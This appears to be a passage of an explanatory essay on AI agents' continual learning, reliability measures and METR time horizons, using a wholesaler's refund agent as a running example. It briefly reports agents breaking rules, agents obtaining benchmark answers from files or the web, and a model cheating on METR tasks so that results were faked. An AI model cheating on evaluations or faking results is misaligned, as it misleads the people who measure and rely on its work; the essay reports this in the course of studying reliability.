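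In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved performance on finance by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three fields. GEPA's weakness may be avoidable, since it carried a single set of instructions from field to field. A harness could keep separate instructions for finance and load them only for finance questions.

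The second experiment tested whether the model could replace old facts with new ones. Harrington and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and built three sets of 500 changed facts. They also tested the model on 50 unchanged facts to see whether the updates damaged its knowledge of them.

Now GEPA learned the most new facts, with a score of 0.24 out of 1 on the last set, while its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation struggled to learn the changes, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model, and 6.2 points above it on its best set, without the same damage. The researchers call a failure to revise old beliefs "catastrophic memorizing", the counterpart of catastrophic forgetting.

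The drop from 0.32 to 0.26 is a difference of only three facts out of the 50 unchanged ones. Many of the Wikipedia edits were also trivial, such as formatting changes. When the researchers removed those edits and gave partial credit, self-distillation no longer lowered the score on the unchanged facts, but it still didn't learn the new ones. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

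The researchers had also altered self-distillation by using the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, rather than a copy with the new information in its context. This would naturally pull the model being trained back towards old facts. None of the eight methods looked up the current article when asked a question, although most firms would handle a changed address that way.

The third experiment used a much noisier signal. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO, which had worked best when facts changed, lost accuracy because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound judgment. GEPA and ACE also did worse on later years. With self-distillation, accuracy on years the model had not yet reached rose from around 50% to 62%. But few such years were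 left by then, and each had only 50 test reports. On a single year, 62% is 31 correct answers, compared with about 25 from guessing, so the difference could be due to chance.

Text and training both improved success on the email chains. ACE raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the eight-billion-weight model's success rate from zero to 40.0%, though that model learned from a stronger model's successful runs rather than its own experience. On ten-step chains, every system's success rate was close to zero.

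Harrington and colleagues conclude that text-based methods are insufficient in most of these situations and that real learning is needed. That seems fair for a small model that rewrites one set of instructions or one playbook. As a general conclusion it goes too far, because they didn't test full transcripts, which did so well in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study. Their more useful finding is that no single method of changing the weights worked in every situation, so a job that involves new products, changing prices and unreliable feedback would probably need several.

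### Whether the weights have to change

Even if Patel is right that no context window can hold what an experienced worker knows, an agent could still look much of it up in documents. Looking things up won't help when the agent doesn't realise a document is relevant, or when the lesson is a habit, such as testing a query before submitting it. Changing the weights is most likely to matter in these cases.

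But Patel himself estimates that models are a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training. A model can use the remark about cents after reading it once in context, but training takes far more text, as the experiment by Yang and colleagues showed. A wholesaler whose customers dispute 40 refunds a year may never produce enough examples to teach an agent good judgment about refunds with present methods. If whole jobs require learning in the weights, they probably also require a better way of training.

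Jessy Lin, who worked on sparse memory finetuning, has co-founded a company called Engram with Dan Biderman. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they want to build a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. They have not yet achieved this. Patel wrote in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

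Douglas expected it much sooner, and by late November 2026 his forecast had not come true. A post from May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, still describes continual learning as something people do better than AI. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, but that is also a forecast. The experiments closest to learning on the job still use models with eight or nine billion weights.

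People can disagree about what counts as "satisfying", and learning from notes did improve during the year, as Epoch AI's board game results showed. That improvement fits the more modest forecast in *When Memories Get Good*, but it falls well short of an agent that masters a job over several months. No published result shows such an agent.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would have agents work for one employer for at least six months, the time Patel says people expect a new employee to take to become useful. It would use a frontier model, since small models may be unusually bad at learning from notes. One agent would keep nothing between tasks, another would keep notes and documents, a third would train its weights on its own work, and a fourth would do both. A new hire doing the same work would show how much there was to learn.

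The trial also has to be long enough to detect small differences between agents. If agents succeed about half the time, a gap of 2.2 points between two of them, the same as the gain from GRPO, reaches twice its standard error only after each has done about 4,100 tasks, which takes just over 100 working days at 40 tasks a day. Giving every agent the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but generalising from the result would still require several employers to take part.

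The employer's prices, rules and staff would need to change during the test, as they do in real firms, and feedback would have to come from busy supervisors who sometimes make mistakes. At the end, the researchers would give the second agent's notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy did as well as a person with six months' experience, the job's tacit knowledge could be written down. Patel's case would be much stronger if the agent with notes stopped improving after a few weeks while the person and the agents with changing weights kept improving. For most leading models, only the developer could run this test, because no one else can change the weights freely.

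## What reliability means and how agents score on it

Reliability means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. An agent could learn a job as well as any employee and still be risky to leave unsupervised. Suppose the wholesaler's agent decides 80% of refunds correctly. The owner would also want to know whether it would decide the same refund the same way tomorrow, and whether anyone can predict which ones it will get wrong.

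### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names help to show the difference. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark averages each figure over its tasks. A high pass@k is useful when there is a way to pick out a successful attempt, as when tests can identify a working program. For an agent that handles refunds, pass^k matters more because every decision takes effect.

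The two figures can be far apart. On *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents that the company Sierra released in June 2024, agents built on GPT-4 succeeded at fewer than half the tasks, and at only about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task eight times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for Agent S3, an agent that operates a computer, running on GPT-5. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% on all ten (pass^10). It therefore never solved about 22% of the tasks, and solved about 42% on some attempts but not others.

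Two agents can each average 80% on ten kinds of refund in different ways. A steady agent always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of getting each kind right on any attempt.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks. It is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

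The steady agent is much easier to deploy. The wholesaler can find out which two kinds of refund it gets wrong, send those to an employee and let the agent handle the rest unchecked. The erratic agent can get any kind of refund wrong, so someone has to check every decision. It would be the better choice only if the wholesaler could easily recognise a correct decision, because the agent could then try each refund five times and would almost always get it right at least once.

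### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions. The researchers, who work at Princeton, took these from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a failure can kill people. They illustrate each with imagined cases:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. An airline's agent might approve a refund on three attempts out of five and refuse it on the other two. Costs can vary too, if one run uses 1,000 tokens and an identical one uses 50,000.
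- **Robustness** is whether it keeps working when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. A travel agent might book the right flight for "departing Friday morning" and the wrong one for "leaving on Friday AM".
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. A code reviewer might claim to be 90% sure of the bugs it reports and be right about only 55% of them.
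- **Safety** has a narrow meaning here. It covers whether the agent keeps to its rules and how much damage it does when it doesn't. Of two file-handling agents that both succeed 80% of the time, one might put documents in the wrong folder and the other might delete them for good.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to agents. An agent may meet any request or web page, so nobody can list its operating conditions, and people disagree about whether an agent has failed if it gets the right result by breaking a rule. They offer their measures as a practical substitute until someone settles these questions.

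Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the traditional definition. They say that anyone who claims a system is reliable should state what counts as a failure, under what conditions the claim holds, and what the evidence is. They add two dimensions to the four, recoverability and governability, which mean roughly that people can undo a failure and keep the system under control. They would also count an agent as successful when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. *τ-bench* gives such an agent credit only if the database ends up in the correct state.

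Evidence that a system is reliable may no longer hold after the system changes, as Yejin Choi warned about safety tests. Pan and colleagues include changes to the system's instructions and tools as well as its model, so even an agent that only adds to its notes may need retesting. They recommend treating every update a system makes to itself as a repair, which means giving it a version number and running a new round of tests.

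### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability depends on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the refunds it is 80% sure of are correct. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group an agent's results by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct results. The score is 1 minus the average gap. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence. An agent with random confidence gets about 0.5, and one with perfect discrimination gets 1.

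Suppose the wholesaler's agent decides 100 refund requests and gets 20 wrong, and an employee has time to check 25. If the agent reports 80% confidence in every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but the employee can only pick 25 at random and will find about five of the 20 mistakes.

Now suppose the agent reports 36% confidence in 25 refunds, of which nine are correct, and about 95% confidence in the other 75, of which 71 are correct. It is as accurate and well calibrated as before, but the employee can now find 16 of the 20 mistakes by checking the 25 low-confidence refunds. This agent's discrimination is 0.84, with ties counted as half.

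Delegation therefore depends on discrimination, because the owner needs to know which decisions are most likely to be wrong. Calibration only helps the owner estimate how many mistakes to expect. A badly calibrated agent can still be useful. If it overstates its confidence by 20 points on every refund, the refunds it is least sure of are still the right ones to check.

### How the Princeton researchers tested 15 models

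Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two benchmarks. *GAIA* has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and people usually get over 90% of them right. On *τ-bench*, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline passenger, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

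They designed a separate test for each dimension:

1. For consistency, each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. Results still varied, because servers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.
2. For robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that kept the meaning but added things like typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, the researchers changed the format of dates and field names, or made tools fail. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
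3. For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
4. For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to check a customer's identity. It also rated how serious they were.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

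### What improved and what didn't

The researchers publish their figures on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. They conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Those two ranges aren't directly comparable, though. Even the least robust model scored 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve and keeps the overall score within a narrow range. The separate measures are more informative. The table compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about four months later. The *GAIA* figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the others from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

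| Measure | GPT-5.2, *GAIA* | GPT-5.5, *GAIA* | GPT-5.2, *τ-bench* | GPT-5.5, *τ-bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 100% | 99% | 95% | 94% |

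Calibration has clearly improved. Scores range from 0.36 to 0.93 across the 15 models. A score of 0.36 means that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 64 percentage points. Early models were often very sure of wrong answers. The Claude models were especially well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on *GAIA*.

Recent models also break fewer rules than early ones, although GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.2. Depending on the model, 67% to 99% of runs had no violation, averaged over both benchmarks. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Recent models' remaining violations could still be serious. GPT-5.5's violations on *τ-bench* had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

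On *GAIA*, consistency barely changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while accuracy nearly doubled. With five runs per question, a consistency score of 0.60 means two runs on the same question ended differently about a quarter of the time. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

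Discrimination on *GAIA* hasn't improved either. The most accurate of the 15 models answered 79.2% of questions correctly but had the worst discrimination, at 0.57, while a model that answered only 12.9% correctly scored 0.73. Perhaps a strong model's remaining mistakes are the ones it has no reason to suspect. Discrimination has generally improved on *τ-bench*, but Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence there was still no better than chance for deciding which results to trust.

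The combined predictability score hides this problem. It is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on *τ-bench*. An agent with the same accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.837, even though its confidence would not help anyone decide which results to check.

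### Consistent success and consistent failure

Outcome consistency treats an agent that always fails a task the same as one that always succeeds. On *GAIA*, a model with 12.9% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.84, matching the highest of any model. Consistency can therefore stay the same even when accuracy rises substantially.

This seems to have happened on *τ-bench*. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 fit three runs for each of the 26 tasks, not the five described in the study. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for instance, matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. With three runs per task, the accuracy and consistency scores together allow only these counts:

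| Tasks out of 26 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Solved some of the time | 6 | 5 |
| Never solved | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

Consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.83, a difference of one task. But pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, rose from about 48% to about 71%, and that gain came from tasks that GPT-5.2 failed every time. This is a big gain in reliability for a firm that wants to hand over as many kinds of request as possible.

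Using fewer runs can also raise the score, because a few runs can agree by luck. The erratic agent's true outcome consistency is 0.36, but it would average about 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.57 with three. If the *τ-bench* scores do come from fewer runs, that may explain part of their lead over the *GAIA* scores.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

A natural objection is that developers could make agents reliable just by improving their accuracy, since an agent that is always right is perfectly consistent and can safely be fully confident in every answer.

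Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current models are far from it, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently, like the steady and erratic agents. In their results on *GAIA*, one model was right 68.5% of the time and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time and scored 0.60. With five runs per question, two runs of the more consistent model would disagree about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5, a much bigger difference than their accuracy would suggest.

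The objection is still partly right. Judging by the *τ-bench* counts, a more capable agent can consistently succeed at tasks that a weaker one consistently fails, so more of the work is safe to delegate. The extra capability doesn't help much with the remaining failures if the agent can't distinguish them from its successes. A firm choosing a model would do best to look at pass^k and discrimination as well as accuracy.

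### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they tested each with a single harness. They plan to try Claude Code and Codex, which could give different results. With only 26 airline tasks, one task can change a score noticeably. A language model judged safety, and its judgments may be unreliable. Some tests could also overstate the agents' reliability, because the best accuracy may require a temperature above zero, which would add variation.

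The finding that agents cope well with broken tools comes from a mild test. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in the pseudocode in their appendix, the harness retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so if the harness worked this way, only about 2% of all calls returned an error to the agent.

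The figures have also changed since the preprint, which covered 14 models according to *New Paper*, a post by members of the team in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A mistake in the original formula gave every task with mixed results a consistency of zero. The researchers also discovered that some agents could get the *GAIA* answers from a file or the web, and they blocked the routes they knew of. Reliability still lags behind accuracy in the final version, which corrects both problems.

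In late November 2026, the tracker included no model released after May, and no outside group seems to have published a replication with newer models, so it is unclear whether the latest models are more consistent or better at recognising their own mistakes. The tests were also short, with a limit of five minutes per task on *τ-bench* and ten on *GAIA*.

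## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most of its long jobs. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, is known for a simple argument to this effect. If each step of a task fails with probability e, and all n steps have to succeed, then

chance of success = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
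|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent with a tenth of the error rate can do a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success. But unless its error rate is zero, it will still fail at tasks that are long enough.

The formula only applies when the steps depend on each other. If the wholesaler's agent handles 1,000 separate refunds and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes about ten mistakes, and the other 990 are still correct. If it makes 1,000 linked changes at the same error rate to move the firm to a new database, and any mistake ruins the result, it will almost certainly fail.

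### Errors that cluster and errors that get fixed

The argument assumes that errors are independent, with the same chance of an error at each step whatever happened before. Suppose instead that an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. On 1,000-step tasks it completes 50%, because it still completes every task in the error-free half.

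The argument also assumes that nobody can repair an error. If an agent notices and fixes a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and fixes none. Programming agents can often fix their errors because they can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but an error such as sending a refund to the wrong customer is harder to undo.

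Ordinary writing shows that at least one number or assumption in the pessimistic version must be wrong. A one-page answer has about 400 tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the page, a model would produce a good page less than 2% of the time. Current models do far better than that, so either errors are much rarer or models recover from many of them. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

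### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measurements come from METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Steps are hard to count and compare, so METR uses the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

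1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, which a single very slow attempt affects less than an ordinary average. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct their scores.
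4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). With β at 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β at 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR also times people who start with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might take much less time.

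A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can add a little or a lot to its difficulty for a model, depending on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

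### The constant failure rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord connected METR's results with the compounding argument. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

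This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. The longest task it can complete with probability q is

t = h × log₂(1/q)

For q = 0.8 this gives 0.32h, and for q = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of only 1 minute 44 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, models would need about three and a half years to reach 99% reliability on tasks they now complete half the time. If horizons double every four months, they would need about two years.

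The prediction for 80% is easy to compare with METR's figures for three models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed the figures for GPT-5. METR published those for Claude Opus 4.5, on its original set of tasks, and for Claude Mythos Preview, on the current set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
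| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

All three models fall well short of the prediction. For Opus 4.5, a curve of the form METR uses, fitted to the two measured horizons, has a β of about 0.58. This curve predicts more failures on short tasks than Ord's constant failure rate does, but fewer on long ones. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 25% under Ord's model. The large gap between the horizons therefore means less dependable work on short tasks, but it also weakens the claim that long tasks are out of reach.

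Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the fitting method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that usually flattens the fitted curve and so widens the gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted a separate curve to METR's data for GPT-5 and put the model's 80% horizon at about 29% of its 50% horizon, compared with 18% in METR's original figures. But Mythos Preview, which METR measured after the correction, still has an 80% horizon that is at most 19% of its 50% horizon.

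Figures from real work also fit Ord's model poorly. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Under Ord's constant failure rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so the agents would complete only 21% of the longer tasks. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose the long ones more carefully.

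The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the curve through Opus 4.5's two measured horizons gives about seven seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and even a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why success falls more slowly than predicted

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. It might make most of its mistakes early, for instance by misunderstanding the request, and be fairly safe once it is on the right track. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" after all. (The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet.)

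The analysis behind this view uses a more general formula:

p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant as a task goes on if κ is 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Fergus Hamilton, whose work Zhao cites, estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. By these estimates, people's success rate falls even more slowly than the models' as tasks get longer.

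But differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can also produce this pattern. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent and half don't, and its failure rate is constant within each kind. Its 50% horizon is 16 hours on the tasks that suit it and one hour on the others. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours. From that, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the agent's is about 40 minutes. The failure rate seems to fall on longer tasks only because most of the ones the agent completes are of the kind that suits it.

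METR's data show this sort of unevenness. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

Zhao proves that the overall curve isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all three models in the table, failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during each task could all produce the same curve. So a gap larger than Ord predicted rules out a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate.

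Repeated attempts can help to separate these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task in both of two attempts should equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the failure rate is lower in the second hour than in the first, a single task with the same chance of success will be longer than two hours, and if the rate is higher, the task will be shorter.

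Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the median model on the current task set, the matching task was about 1.6 times as long, which would mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. No model's ratio was clearly above two in any of the main analyses. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that suggests the same pattern. In that analysis, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four (pass^4) is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

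The evidence for a rising failure rate is fragile, however. On METR's older task set, all five leading models were clearly below two when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. On the newer set, only three of the five models that could be tested this way were. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured human times directly, none of the ten leading models was clearly below two. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks contain harder problems, the failure rate will seem to rise even if an agent doesn't get worse as it works. Zhao is the preprint's only author and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so the work deserves an independent check.

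To settle the question, researchers would need to stop the same task at several points and repeat each version many times. For now, the evidence better supports the conclusion that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether the curve describes a typical task or the average over all tasks.

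### What happens during a long run

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the experiments, in which researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan a task required, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Earlier errors still raised the error rate on later steps in models that answered directly. But when Qwen3 reasoned before each answer, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

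A transformer could easily behave this way, because its own mistakes become part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. A wrong total in the wholesaler's sales report may lead the agent to misread the next table, or make further careless mistakes more likely. Under LeCun's assumptions this wouldn't change the success rate, since the first error ruins the task. It matters when errors can be fixed, because an agent that leaves one mistake in its context may soon have several to find. Starting a fresh context with a summary of only verified results might help, though a mistake that remained in the summary would cause the same problem.

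Reasoning for longer doesn't always help. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that the longer models reason, the more incoherent their errors become, meaning that the errors vary between attempts instead of repeating. Such a model is hard to delegate to, like the erratic agent in the refund example, though comparing several attempts may expose its errors.

Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain much of the progress so far. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in METR's horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The horizons already account for recovery from mistakes, because an agent that fixes its mistakes before submitting its work counts as successful.

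Asking a model to check its own answer is less dependable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models can spoil right answers when asked to reconsider them. Suppose the wholesaler's agent decides 80 of 100 refunds correctly and then reviews them all. If it repairs 30% of its mistakes but spoils 10% of its correct decisions, it corrects six decisions and spoils eight. The more accurate an agent is, the easier it is for a review to do harm. At 95% accuracy, an agent has to be 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for the review to leave its accuracy unchanged.

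During review, a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. An experiment can hide this problem if it stops the review as soon as the model reaches the correct answer, because a real agent has no answer key and can't know to stop there. *The Ineliminable Anchor* therefore recommends counting both the wrong answers that review corrects and the correct answers it spoils, and keeping training feedback separate from the information the agent has while it works.

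Self-correction is much more promising when the model has evidence from outside itself. A failed test or a database error message gives the agent a reason to change one answer and leave the others alone. So does reading back the result of an action, as some of Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents did. These checks catch only mistakes that leave a visible trace. If the agent has misunderstood the refund policy, every record will match what it intended even though the refunds are wrong.

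### Why the measurements are under strain

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon accurately only if its tasks include some that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. The best models now solve many of the hardest tasks, so their estimated success rate falls to 50% at a task length beyond most of the data, and small changes in the results can move that point a long way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

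The human times are also uncertain for long tasks, because few professionals will spend days on a test. METR (2026) had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in its current set that take eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. For an employer, the low figure is more relevant, because a faked result is worthless and may be harder to notice than an ordinary failure.

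METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

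These results are probably a better guide to ordinary office work than another very long programming task would be. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents achieve on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Open-ended work also lacks many of the signals that help an agent fix its mistakes. An agent can tell something is wrong when a program crashes, but a poor recommendation about which supplier to use can look reasonable for months.

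## When an agent can be left unsupervised

A poor choice of supplier does little harm if an employee notices it the same afternoon, but a lot if nobody looks at it for months. So before leaving its agent unsupervised, the wholesaler has to consider how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure would do, how likely a checker is to catch it, and how much the checking costs.

### Four degrees of supervision

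Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders stock from suppliers. The firm could supervise it in any of these ways:

- **Approval of each action.** The harness pauses before every order until an employee agrees to it.
- **Review of results.** The agent prepares the week's orders alone, and an employee reads the finished list before the firm sends it.
- **Spot checks.** Orders go out at once, and an employee later examines a sample, perhaps one in 20.
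- **No supervision.** Orders go out and nobody looks at them unless something visibly goes wrong.

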